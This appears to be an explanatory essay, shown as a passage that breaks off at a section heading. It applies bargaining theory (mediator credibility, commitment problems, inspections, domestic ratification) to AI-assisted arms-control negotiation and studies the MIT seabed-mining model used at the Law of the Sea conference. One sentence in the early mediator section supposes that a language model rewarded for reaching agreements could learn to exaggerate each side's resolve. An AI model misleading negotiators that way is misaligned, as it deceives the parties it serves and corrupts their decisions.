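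Negotiators may not believe even a well-informed mediator. In Kydd's model, the mediator has its own evidence about whether one side is willing to fight. If the other side believes a warning that its opponent will fight, it concedes more and conflict becomes less likely. A mediator who only wants peace will therefore give this warning whether or not it is true, so the listener will ignore it. The listener will believe the warning only from a mediator who shares its interests, because such a mediator would rather have said that no concession was necessary.

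Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982 an American envoy truthfully told Argentina's leader that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The leader did not believe him, and Kydd points out that the Americans sympathised with Britain. In 1999 Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, warned the Serbian leader about a NATO invasion, and he gave way. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, found that building trust between two parties takes a different sort of mediator, one that cares about the issue but holds a moderate position on it. A mediator that only wants cooperation also fails to build trust.

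An AI mediator might avoid the problem of credibility. Kydd objects that the mediator in economic theory is "an automaton" with no aims of its own, but a computer program could be one. If both governments could confirm that the program reported its evidence truthfully, they would not have to consider its aims. Confirming this would be easier for a short program than for a language model. A model rewarded in training when talks ended in agreement could learn to exaggerate each side's resolve, as Kydd's peace-loving mediator does.

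### A mediator that controls what each side learns

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, the parties hide their strength rather than their costs. A mediator with no power or information of its own can make war less likely than simple direct talks would, by sometimes not telling a strong side that its opponent is weak.

Suppose each side has a 3/7 chance of being strong, and that war destroys a fifth of whatever is in dispute. In a war between equals each side expects 0.4. A strong side expects 0.6 against a weak one, which expects 0.2. Each side tells the mediator its strength in private, and the best mediator then follows this rule:

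| What the parties report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes half each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.6 for the strong side and 0.4 for the weak side 60% of the time, and half each 40% of the time |
| Both strong | Proposes half each 53% of the time, and walks away 47% of the time, which leads to war |

A strong side would fight if it knew its opponent was weak. But when the mediator offers it half, its opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong, so the strong side expects 0.5 from fighting and might as well accept. A weak side expects about 0.47 whether it tells the truth or claims to be strong, so it has no reason to lie.

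The risk of war is 8.6% with this mediator, compared with 14.3% in the best direct talks in which both sides tell the truth. If the parties exchanged no information, it would be at least 43%, so most of the improvement comes from honest communication and the mediator's secrecy adds less. Hörner and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Fey and Ramsay to the kind of information involved. A mediator can use secrecy to make a strong side unsure whether it would win, but not to make a state unsure of its own costs, which it always knows.

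The weak point is the mediator's promise to walk away. When both sides say they are strong, the mediator knows that both would accept half, but it must still abandon the talks 47% of the time, because otherwise weak sides would claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues accept that a mediator who can't keep this promise may do no better than direct talks. A human diplomat would find it very hard to keep. A program could keep it reliably, but after it ended the talks, the two governments could call each other and agree on half each. If they expected to do that, the threat would no longer deter lies. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested a computer mediator of this kind and found that people were more honest with it but did not reach peace more often.

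### Keeping a secret and checking that it is true

Forethought suggests cryptographic security, which would stop a mediator from leaking a government's limit but would not show whether that limit is true. That requires a separate check, and how hard the check is depends on the secret.

An inspector might be able to check what a government says about its chips, data centres and training runs, because these are physical things. The worst terms a president would accept, known as the reservation value, can't be inspected in the same way. Fey and Ramsay point out that a mediator can learn about resolve, ideology or personal preferences only if the party that has them is willing to be honest. A confidential auditor could therefore help with hidden strength, but not with hidden reservation values.

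Verifying each side's strength would also help more than keeping it secret. In the example from Hörner and colleagues, a mediator that could verify which sides were strong would no longer have to walk away from anyone, because it did that only to deter lies. It could propose half each to equals and 0.6 to a strong side facing a weak one, and both sides would accept every time. The risk of war would fall from 8.6% to zero. A weak state could no longer bluff, but it would still do better than in a war.

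### Can a mediator make lying rarely worthwhile?

Forethought hopes that lying to the mediator will rarely be a good idea, will not help much, or will benefit the liar only in circumstances that are hard to identify. It does not try to eliminate lying entirely, because that would mean giving up many good deals.

The first two hopes are reasonable for everyday negotiations. In the example with values between 0 and 1, a mediator could completely remove the incentive to lie and still capture 84% of the gains, and a company that uses such a system every week might happily accept the loss. Treaties are different because a single deal matters so much. A government might devote large resources to improving its terms slightly. The deals lost by removing the incentive to lie are also those that the two parties only just prefer to no agreement. An agreement to limit frontier AI could easily be one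 of these, and losing it might harm the rest of the world far more than the two governments.

The third hope is weaker because it relies on the parties being unable to work out when to lie. If the mediator's code were transparent, a government could run its own copy, try thousands of false limits against its best guess about the other side, and see which worked best. Eidenmüller expects sophisticated AI negotiators to keep their advantage in automated negotiations, and this is one way they might do it. Hiding the code would make the search harder, but each government would then have to trust whoever wrote it.

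## Commitment: why rivals may reject terms that both prefer

Two governments with no secrets from each other might still turn down a deal that both prefer to racing, because neither can be sure that the other will keep it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained how this can happen. He began by asking why states fight at all. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some settlement that gives each side at least what it expects from fighting and spares both the losses.

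In his example, two states divide $100. They can fight instead, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each state, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The argument needs three fairly mild assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory, even if the states disagree about it. Leaders must not prefer a gamble to a sure share of the same average value. The thing in dispute must be divisible.

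An AI race is costly too, so the same argument should apply. In the earlier example, both parties insist on 85 points and no deal is possible. But if a treaty could divide anything that a race could win, the race cannot be worth 85 points to both sides. At least one government must be too optimistic, and better information might lower its reservation value.

### Three reasons why states fight anyway

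Private information is one reason. If each state in the example is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split satisfies both. Comparing evidence may not help. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew the strength of its own army much better than Russia did. Russia would have had no reason to believe an announcement of that strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A government with a secret advance in AI would face the same difficulty, since a convincing demonstration might help its rival copy the advance. A mediator can reduce this problem but, by the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, can't always remove it.

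States may also fight over something indivisible. Only one prince could take the Spanish throne in the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing explanation for war, because states can usually pay each other, bring in other issues or take turns. They could also draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts. If two governments thought only one could win the AI race, a bargaining assistant might propose that the winner share the revenue. But the winner could stop paying, just as the loser of a lottery could refuse to accept the result. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem.

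A commitment problem can arise even when two states agree on all the facts. Suppose they dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit now, so owning it forever is worth 10. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would suffer losses worth 2 by fighting. War is therefore worth 3 to each, and an even split forever is worth 5. But both know that from next year one state's chance of winning will be 70%, and that it will then be able to demand all but 0.1 a year. Even if the rising state gives up the whole prize this year, the declining state gets 1 now and 0.9 for all later years, a total of 1.9, which is less than the 3 it can expect from attacking now.

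The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. Searching for a better split would not help, because both states already prefer the even split to war and the problem is that the rising state cannot commit to honouring it.

Fearon points out that a rising state may have reason to give up part of the source of its new strength. In this example, the declining state would no longer attack if its rival's chance of winning rose to only about 57%. A ceiling on AI training could have this effect by limiting the growth in power itself. An assistant could therefore make a deal more likely by proposing a limit on present capabilities instead of a promise about future behaviour. Both sides would need to expect the limit to last.

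### How patient the rivals must be

A repeated game shows when a limit can last without a world government to enforce it. In each period, each of two states either restrains its AI programme or races. A state gets 3 if both restrain their programmes, 5 if it races alone and 1 if both race. If either state catches the other cheating, both race forever.

The discount factor *d* is the value today of one point next period. It is lower for a government that is impatient or doubts the agreement will last that long. If cheating goes unseen for *k* periods, the cheating government gets 5 points in each of those periods and 1 in each period afterwards. Multiplying the discounted totals by (1 − *d*) converts them to per-period averages. Restraint then averages 3, and cheating averages 5(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *d*ᵏ, or 5 − 4*d*ᵏ. Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating only if *d*ᵏ is at least 1/2.

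Fearon (1998) derived a general version of this condition in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. It also shows that lopsided agreements are harder to keep. If a deal gives one state 4 and the other 2, the state with 2 has more to gain by cheating, so *d*ᵏ must be at least 3/4 for the deal to hold.

| Periods before the other side responds (*k*) | Minimum *d* if the deal pays 3 each | Minimum *d* if the deal pays 4 and 2 |
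|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

An assistant could influence both the division of the gains and *k*. It could favour packages that leave neither side much worse off than the other, even if a lopsided package had a higher total score. It could also propose more frequent inspections, which would shorten the time that cheating goes undetected.

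The delay includes the time it takes to detect a violation and the time the other side takes to respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If inspectors find a breach after one period and their government argues about it for two more, *k* is 3. An assistant could draft a treaty clause specifying the response in advance, but a government would still have to carry out that response.

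The threat to race forever is also unrealistic, since both states would soon want to return to restraint. With these payoffs, a state that cheats gains 2 in each period it goes undetected and loses 2 in each period of punishment. To deter cheating, any suspension of the agreement must therefore last longer than the cheating did. An assistant can use this when helping to draft a treaty, but it has no comparable way to raise *d*, which depends on things like how long a government expects to be in power.

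### When one breach brings a permanent lead

The repeated game assumes that the victim can always go back to racing on equal terms. Fearon's 1995 paper describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation cannot keep the peace, however long they expect to live near each other, because the one who is shot dead cannot retaliate.

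Suppose a breach has a probability *s* of giving the cheat a permanent lead, worth 5 in every later period. Restraint then holds only if *d*ᵏ(1 − *s*) is at least 1/2. If *s* is above 1/2, no amount of patience can sustain restraint. If *d* is 0.9 and cheating goes unseen for three periods, *s* can be no higher than about 31%. If a permanent lead is worth 10 instead of 5, because the winner can dictate terms, that limit falls to about 14%.

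Nobody knows the real value of *s* for frontier AI. It depends on how quickly a secret lead could turn into an advantage that a rival could not undo by copying, spying or catching up. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong forum post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

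Dividing a deal into small reciprocal steps can lower the stakes. Fearon considers states that bargain over strategically important land, where each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. He finds that this can cause war only if even the smallest possible transfer of land greatly changes the odds of victory. An AI assistant could be good at designing a sequence of small steps in which each side makes a concession of similar military value and checks the other's before going on.

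Staging works less well against secret cheating. If each government shuts down a tenth of its largest data centres at a time, neither can lose much by going first. But a government could make every agreed concession and still train a powerful system at an undeclared site. To make such a breach less decisive, the terms would have to let the honest side restart quickly, for example by storing its chips instead of destroying them. Stored chips would also help a cheating government, so the gain is uncertain.

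### Why a lasting agreement is harder to negotiate

Patience helps enforce an agreement but can make it harder to reach. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states choose between two enforceable deals, each of which favours one of them. Both suffer while they hold out, and the first to give in gets the worse deal. The longer the deal will last and the more the states care about the future, the more each can gain by holding out.

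If *x* and *y* are the first state's yearly payoffs from its better and worse deals, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the yearly costs of having no deal, and *r* is the rate at which both states discount the future, the average delay is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

unless one side gives in at once. Fearon sets *x* at 1, *y* at 0 and both costs at 5. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the average delay is one year. At 5% it is two years, and at 1% it is ten.

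The case for an assistant is stronger in this model than in the repeated game. Fearon assumes that there are only two deals because others are hard to develop, partly since every new offer requires agreement among the ministries and interest groups at home. Making proposals easier to develop could narrow the gap between the deals on the table. If *x* were 0.75 and *y* were 0.25, the average delay at a 10% discount rate would fall from a year to just under six months. However, Fearon warns that when states don't know how much the other side loses by holding out, they may hold out to show that they are tough, even if many compromises are available.

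An assistant might also suggest a short agreement with an option to renew, which would make bargaining easier because less would be at stake. But a government that expected the agreement to end soon would also have less to lose by cheating, so the agreement would be harder to enforce. An assistant could compare agreements of different lengths, but it could not remove this trade-off.

The model also suggests caution about what negotiators say. Governments that expect no deal to be enforceable have no reason to bargain seriously, and may not bargain at all. Talks will therefore tend to take place where cheating is manageable, and people who study them will see governments arguing mainly about terms. An assistant with a good record in such talks might still be of little use to governments that have avoided negotiating because they fear cheating.

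### Inspections that show too little or too much

Inspections could make cheating easier to catch, but governments often refuse them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the transparency-security trade-off. In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to use what it has learned in an attack or an arms race than to keep the deal. That state cannot credibly promise not to use the information, so the need for inspection creates a commitment problem of its own.

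Suppose that deterring a state from cheating takes a 70% chance of detection, and satellites alone provide 40%. Each site the state opens to inspectors adds 10 percentage points, so it has to open three. If the inspectors would learn something dangerous only at the fifth site, a deal is possible. If they would learn it at the second, no deal is possible, because opening enough sites to deter cheating would also reveal the dangerous information.

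Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. This suggests that even the gunslingers could make peace if each could always see the other's hands. A state that could detect a breach as soon as it began would be no worse off than in an open race, as long as complying had not weakened it.

To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman studied how well officials in several negotiations thought they could catch cheating, and what secrets they thought inspections might expose. The arms races in the study account for about 40% of world military spending over the past two centuries.

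| Arms to limit | What rivals could see without inspections | What inspections might expose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Years of construction in open shipyards | Not relevant, since spying was enough | Limits without inspections |
| Air and land forces in the same period | Too little, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly switch to military use | Britain's shortage of war supplies, among other weaknesses | No limits |
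| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | Too little, because Iraq had hidden programmes before | How Saddam Hussein protected himself from coups | No lasting deal |
| American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | Too little, because the launchers were mobile | Secrets of other weapons, until negotiators narrowed the inspections | A ban with inspections |

The results fit the theory well, but politics also influenced officials' judgements of the danger. The Soviet Union accepted missile inspections partly because its political leaders decided that the military was objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect secrets. Leaders who want a deal may find inspections less threatening.

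Fearon also puts less weight on monitoring as an obstacle to a deal in the early Cold War. He cites a 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, which argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. If Washington held out mainly because it expected better terms later, even perfect inspections would not have produced a deal.

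A limit on AI training is more like a limit on interwar air forces than a limit on warships. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note that almost all technology has civilian and military uses, and states don't want to give up the valuable civilian ones. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the trade-off between transparency and security is worst when a banned activity looks like a permitted one and takes place alongside other secrets. An AI data centre may hold a company's model designs as well as military work.

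The missile treaty is good evidence that new terms can change this. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed opening only one production site and using a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The sensor let the Soviet Union prove that missiles leaving the site complied with the ban while disclosing little else. Forethought's confidential auditor is also meant to prove compliance with little disclosure.

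An assistant could look for similar measurements, such as a record of electricity use or chip activity that would distinguish a large training run from other work. Engineers would still have to build the measuring device, and both governments would have to trust it. An assistant might also propose a broader limit that is easier to check. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, and verified the ban without inspectors, but the damage to their economies would have been enormous. A cap on all large data centres would involve a similar trade-off, and an assistant could estimate how much civilian use each government would lose for a given gain in certainty.

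Handing the inspections to a neutral third party would help only if both sides trusted it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. The United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

### Getting the deal past people at home

A government may also break a promise that it meant to keep. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other and with their own legislatures, ministries and interest groups. Dictatorships have a version of this problem too, because any group that can block a deal has a part in ratifying it. A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would gain enough support at home, and a deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

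Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, when a government cheats out of self-interest, from involuntary defection, when a government cannot get its promise approved or carried out. Inspections and threats of retaliation are aimed at voluntary defection. They do little when an American president signs a treaty but can't get the two-thirds Senate vote needed to ratify it.

New terms can enlarge a win-set, the range of deals a government can get approved at home. At a 1978 summit in Bonn, West Germany agreed to spend more to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and the United States agreed to lift its controls on oil prices. In each country, a powerful minority already wanted the policy but could not get it adopted alone, and foreign pressure helped it prevail. The United States also delayed the politically damaging part of lifting the controls until after the 1980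 election. The three governments kept almost all their promises, but they were allies, and the promises did not put their security at risk.

An assistant could search for packages of this kind by modelling the factions in each government, and could schedule unpopular steps away from elections. It would do badly with a single score sheet for each country, because a ministry with a veto will block the package with the highest total score if the ministry cares only about the issue its government gives up in the trade.

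Negotiators also have a reason to exaggerate their troubles at home, since a small win-set can be an advantage. When the United States negotiated the Panama Canal treaty, its secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept it. An AI assistant could compare such a warning with votes and public statements, but it would have much less evidence if a general or a party committee that met in secret held the veto.

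According to New Books Network (2026), Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. No AI assistant could create such an opportunity, but negotiators could act on it sooner if they already had a draft they had checked for verifiability and domestic support.

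## The computer model in the Law of the Sea negotiations

In the late 1970s, delegates to the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea used a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to help work out what companies should pay to mine the deep ocean floor. This is the best-documented case of a computer model influencing the terms of a treaty. The conference ran from 1973 to 1982, and nearly every state attended. Delegates agreed on the payments, but the United States then rejected the whole convention, mostly for reasons unrelated to the payments.

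### Who would pay, and for what

The minerals were in manganese nodules, lumps on the ocean floor that contain nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1965 the mining engineer John Mero estimated that the Pacific alone held 1.66 trillion tons of nodules and wrote that mining could start at any time. Two years later Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the deep seabed as the "common heritage of mankind" and using its wealth to help developing countries in particular.

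*A theoretical analysis of the Law of the Sea negotiation* (Kikugawa, 1999) describes how states were divided. The developing countries negotiated together as the Group of 77. Some of them, including India and Kuwait, wanted a strong international body that could mine the seabed itself. The industrial states, whose companies had the technology, preferred a weak body that would only register or license miners. Under the eventual compromise, companies would mine under contract to an International Seabed Authority, which would also have its own mining company, called the Enterprise.

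Delegates then had to decide how much the companies would pay the Authority and who would finance the Enterprise, which had no money. India demanded that companies pay a fee for mining rights, and the United States refused, according to *Law of the Sea Conference* in LitCharts' study guide to the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*.

Neither government could easily tell what effect a given fee would have, because nobody had ever run a commercial mine on the deep seabed. The effect depended on the cost of ships, pipes and a refinery, on tax rules and on metal prices over several decades. The four industry consortia preparing to mine knew most about the costs, and they had an obvious reason to make mining sound barely profitable. This private information was an easier problem than a hidden reservation value, because outside engineers could estimate the costs themselves.

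### How the model worked

J. D. Nyhart, who later worked on the ONDINE II mediation program, led the team that built the model. *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* (Doelling, 1978) summarised it for companies and government agencies. The model simulated one venture that would collect three million tons of nodules a year for 25 years and refine them on land.

Users could change almost all of the model's nearly 200 inputs, including the depth of the site, the metal content of the nodules, the interest rate and the tax rules. The engineering and financial calculations were linked, so if a user entered a deeper site, the program recalculated the pumping power, the best pipe size and the cost of the mining ship. If the port was further away, it calculated how many ore carriers the venture would need and how large they should be.

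The program assigned every cost to a particular year. For each year of production, it subtracted operating costs, depreciation and interest from revenue, then calculated the tax and the remaining cash. It discounted the cash from later years because investors lose what they could have earned on the money while they wait for it. The sum of the discounted amounts is the project's net present value. The discount rate at which that value falls to zero is the internal rate of return, which investors can compare with what they would earn elsewhere.

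In the baseline case, the company would spend about $560 million before it sold any metal. Of this, $493 million would be capital investment, more than two-thirds of that for a refinery much like existing ones on land. Production would start in the sixth year. It would cost about $100 million a year and bring in $258 million, two-thirds of it from nickel. The internal rate of return would be 18.14%.

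The model gave a single answer for each set of inputs and attached no probabilities. To deal with uncertainty, Nyhart's team ran more than 100 variations. If revenue was 25% lower, the rate of return fell by almost half, to 9.51%. A two-year delay before the company invested reduced the rate only to 17.01%, but the same delay between investment and production reduced it to 12.95%, because the company would already have spent its money and have nothing to sell.

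### Why an early fee does so much damage

India favoured a large payment at the outset, but by the same reasoning about time, such a payment could deter investors. Suppose a company must pay $60 million at the start of the project, five years before production begins, and investors require a return of at least 16% because the business is risky. At that discount rate, Doelling gives the baseline project a net present value of about $36 million. The fee would turn this into a loss of about $24 million, so investors would put their money elsewhere and the Authority would get nothing.

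The table compares this fee with two ways of paying later. It assumes that the Authority, as a patient public body, discounts future money at only 5%, and it ignores any tax relief on the payments. The rates of return are interpolated from the model's published results.

| Payment to the Authority | Total paid | Rate of return | Project's value to investors at 16% | Payment's value to the Authority at 5% |
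|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 18.1% | +$36 million | $0 |
| $60 million at the start | $60 million | 14.9% | −$24 million | $60 million, if anyone invests |
| $60 million in the sixth year | $60 million | 16.7% | +$12 million | $45 million |
| $10 million in each of the 25 years of production | $250 million | 16.5% | +$7 million | $110 million |

The yearly payments total more than four times the initial fee but cost investors only about half as much in present value, so both sides should prefer them. This joint gain exists because the two sides discount the future differently, and it would have been hard to find by arguing about whether $60 million was fair.

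A share of profits would also reduce the company's risk. Yearly revenue exceeds operating costs by $158 million, and a fixed charge of $10 million is about 6% of that. If revenue fell by a quarter, a 6% share would come to about $6 million, while the fixed charge would stay at $10 million. The Authority would take on more risk, since it would receive very little from a poor mine.

This still leaves a lot to disagree about. Investors who need a 16% return could pay at most about $12.5 million a year, while investors who would accept 12% could pay about $32 million. The companies knew which return was closer to their real minimum, and they had good reason to claim they needed 16%. Nyhart's team could estimate the cost of a pipe or a ship without the companies' help, but it had no comparable way to find out that minimum.

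### How delegates came to use it

MIT published the model in 1978, after several years of deadlock over mining. Quaker and Methodist groups that followed the conference arranged meetings where the MIT team could explain the model to delegates informally. In August 1979 James Sebenius, then working with the American delegation, and Lance Antrim, who had helped build the model, wrote an informal conference paper on a Norwegian proposal for the payments.

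Judging by its funding, the MIT team was not especially neutral. *Toward Deep Ocean Mining in the Nineties* (Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 1982) acknowledges money for the team's continuing project from the US Department of Commerce and the State Department's own Law of the Sea Office. A delegate from the Group of 77 could reasonably have dismissed the team's work as an American product.

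Several things probably made up for this. The team had developed more than 75% of its cost estimates independently of the four consortia, then asked the consortia, banks, other technical schools and government agencies to review drafts. Anyone who doubted an assumption could change it and run the program again. The results were also awkward for both sides, since they suggested that a large early fee would deter investors but that a mine could afford to pay something.

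Tommy Koh, a Singaporean diplomat, chaired the group that negotiated the financial terms and later became president of the conference. Harvard Law School's *Koh receives 2014 Great Negotiator Award* (2014) cites his success in leading it. With the model, delegates could compare rival proposals by their effects on the same mine, and Koh could look for a compromise that brought in revenue without driving investors away.

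The model also made it easier for countries to back down. In *The computer as mediator*, an article on four policy negotiations that used models, Sebenius (1982) writes that a model can let opponents move from entrenched positions without "conceding" to each other. India could reconsider a large initial fee because a university's calculations had shown that the fee would discourage mining, without having to say that American pressure had worked. The United States could accept payments it had previously refused, because the calculations showed that companies could afford them. Sebenius adds that a model can play this role only if it appears independent and credible.

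The draft treaty that came out of the talks had four kinds of payment:

- a fee of $500,000 to apply for a contract
- a fixed charge of $1 million a year, which the company could deduct from its later payments
- a royalty of 2% on production, rising to 4% later in the mine's life
- a share of profits, from 35% to 50% at first and from 40% to 70% later

The company would pay very little before it earned revenue, and the higher rates would apply only after it had recovered its investment. Within each period, the profit share would rise with the mine's profitability. These terms let the two sides agree without settling their disagreement about future profits. Governments that expected the seabed to make companies rich would collect a large share if they were right, and companies that expected thin profits would pay little if that happened instead. A search tool that considered only compromises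 between the two forecasts would have missed this solution.

Delegates also agreed on how to fund the Enterprise. Governments would lend it half the cost of its first mine, interest-free, and guarantee its borrowing for the other half. Based on the 1978 cost estimate of $560 million, governments would have lent about $280 million.

### How much credit the model deserves

Nyhart and Samarasan write in their 1987 paper on negotiation software that the model "helped to bring consensus" at the conference. Sebenius (1984), in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, also describes a sophisticated agreement on the finances of mining and of the Enterprise. But Nyhart built the model, Sebenius worked on the talks, and the popular account in *Getting to Yes* draws on Sebenius, a colleague of its authors. These accounts make it likely that the model changed some delegates' minds about early fees, but they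 can't show that the conference would have failed to agree on the payments without it. Experienced negotiators might have reached a profit share on their own, since governments had long taxed mines on land in similar ways.

The model's figures also changed a lot. *A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 1984) raised the capital cost to $1,121 million and doubled the yearly operating cost to $217 million. Inflation explains part of the increase, but the team had also studied the engineering in more detail and obtained more data from industry. Another study, *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (1982), put the gross investment for a mine of the same size at almost $1.5 billion.

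In the 1984 version of the model, the expected return after inflation was 9.21%, rising to 21.96% under favourable assumptions and falling to −6% under unfavourable ones. Nyhart and his colleagues admitted that "no one knows with confidence what a deep ocean mining project will cost". Delegates who relied on the 1978 return of about 18% may therefore have been negotiating over profits that mining would never produce. Such an overestimate would have made the Group of 77's demands look more affordable than they were.

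The case against an early fee does not depend on these figures. Paying years before revenue arrives is costly at any plausible level of cost, and worse if profits are lower than expected. A profit share adjusts automatically when a forecast is wrong. The model was therefore useful for choosing the form of payment, even though its estimate of how much a mine would earn deserved little trust. When Kikugawa wrote in 1999, commercial mining of the nodules had still not begun, so nobody had been able to check the forecasts against a working mine.

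The 1984 version suggests that the agreed payments were bearable. They would have totaled about $437 million over the life of the mine but reduced the rate of return by only about one percentage point, whereas a 25% fall in revenue would have reduced it by more than six. Nyhart and colleagues concluded that other business risks threatened a venture more than the treaty's financial terms did.

### The disputes that the model left out

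Money was not the main issue for many of the governments involved, which helps explain why the United States walked away even though the payments were manageable. Before MIT published the model, Barkenbus (1977) argued in *Seabed Negotiations* that the Group of 77 mostly wanted political control over mining. Coastal states had already claimed nearly all the offshore oil and gas, so the nodules were the only valuable resource left to share, and they looked less valuable than developing countries had once hoped. In 1973 Venezuela's representative said that common heritage meant sharing the benefits but "above all" taking a full part in managing the resource.

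American officials misread this, according to Barkenbus. They thought developing countries would give up their political aims in exchange for economic gains elsewhere in the treaty, and that a few exporters of copper and other minerals were causing the deadlock. So in 1976 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger offered temporary limits on seabed production to protect the exporters' prices. The exporters were pleased, but they could not persuade the rest of the Group of 77, to whom the United States had offered no comparable political concession.

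A bargaining assistant could easily repeat this mistake. If American officials had filled in a score sheet for the Group of 77 in 1976, they would have given many points to revenue and few to control. The search might then have returned a package well suited to interests the Group of 77 did not have. Barkenbus reports that the Americans heard the group's statements about control but dismissed them as rhetoric. More documents would therefore not have helped unless somebody read them differently.

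The mining companies also had concerns that the model did not cover. Nyhart and colleagues list five parts of the treaty that worried them most:

- the financial terms
- the compulsory transfer of technology
- limits on production
- limits on mine sites
- uncertainty about how the Authority would behave

The optimistic and pessimistic scenarios leave out technology transfer and both kinds of limit. They include uncertainty about the Authority only as a possible source of delay.

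That delay could cost a company more than the payments. In the 1984 version, a two-year delay just before production cut the rate of return from 9.21% to 6.64%, more than twice the effect of all the treaty's financial terms. Once a company had built its ships and refinery, it would be vulnerable to anyone who could delay its operations. The companies therefore had a financial reason, as well as an ideological one, to care more about who ran the Authority than about the royalty. This is a commitment problem, because a fair payment schedule is worth little to a company that cannot rely on the Authority to let it mine.

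The American congressional watchdog, GAO (1982), reported that the companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on seabed technology but had since reduced their investment markedly. The industry argued that the draft treaty did not protect it well enough to justify spending more.

In 1980 delegates expected to finish the convention the following spring. Ronald Reagan then became president, and his administration tried to reopen the mining provisions. Its main objection was that the Authority's decision-making rules would give too little weight to the countries that would provide the money. In July 1982 Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. In terms of two-level games, the change of government had shrunk the American win-set after most of the negotiating was done.

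Germany and the United Kingdom also rejected the convention. *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) attributes this mainly to unresolved philosophical and ideological disagreements about how to run the seabed. Similarly, Sebenius had concluded that models in general can help negotiators learn, communicate and find joint gains, but that their "special kind of rationality" may be irrelevant when basic values or ideologies clash.

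The two parts of the negotiation resemble different rows of the earlier example with two issues. On payments, India's opening demand and the American refusal both fell outside the zone of possible agreement, but the zone existed and the model helped delegates find it. On control of the Authority, the Reagan administration and the Group of 77 had no such zone in 1982, and better financial terms could not create one. Because the convention was a single package, the failure to agree on control also undid the financial agreement.

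### What changed by 1994

A deal became possible when governments changed what they wanted. The United Nations secretary-general began new consultations in 1990, after what Nandan and colleagues call significant ideological, political and economic changes around the world. An agreement adopted in 1994 removed the compulsory transfer of technology and the subsidy for the Enterprise from the mining rules, and gave each group of states on the Authority's council a way to protect its interests. Industrial states could now join the convention, although the United States stayed out.

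The 1994 agreement also replaced the detailed schedule of royalties and profit shares with general principles and left the Authority to design a fair system later, so little remains of the terms that the MIT model helped to produce.

The Authority later had to return to the same question, this time with several models. DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019) compared an African, a Chinese and a German model with a new one from a different MIT team. The Chinese model implied that the royalty should not exceed 2%. The African model assumed a cobalt price almost 30% above the next-highest forecast, apparently because of a recent price spike, and so made mining look more profitable. The new MIT model calculated royalties at a different stage of production from the other three, which treated mining and refining as a single business.

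The Authority had commissioned the new MIT model, and the model's builders later compared all four models in a report published by the International Seabed Authority (2022). They never had access to the German model, so they worked from a written report on it and German officials' answers. In the 1970s, delegates who disliked a result could change an assumption in the earlier MIT model and see what happened, which is much harder to do when one side doesn't share its model.

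## Negotiation support systems after the Law of the Sea

After the seabed talks, Nyhart and others at MIT tried to turn a model built for one treaty into general negotiation tools. Such programs are called negotiation support systems. Some simulate the problem the parties are arguing about, as the seabed mining model did. Others search for a settlement, which is closer to what a bargaining assistant would do. Diplomats have used the simulations more.

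### The MIT programme

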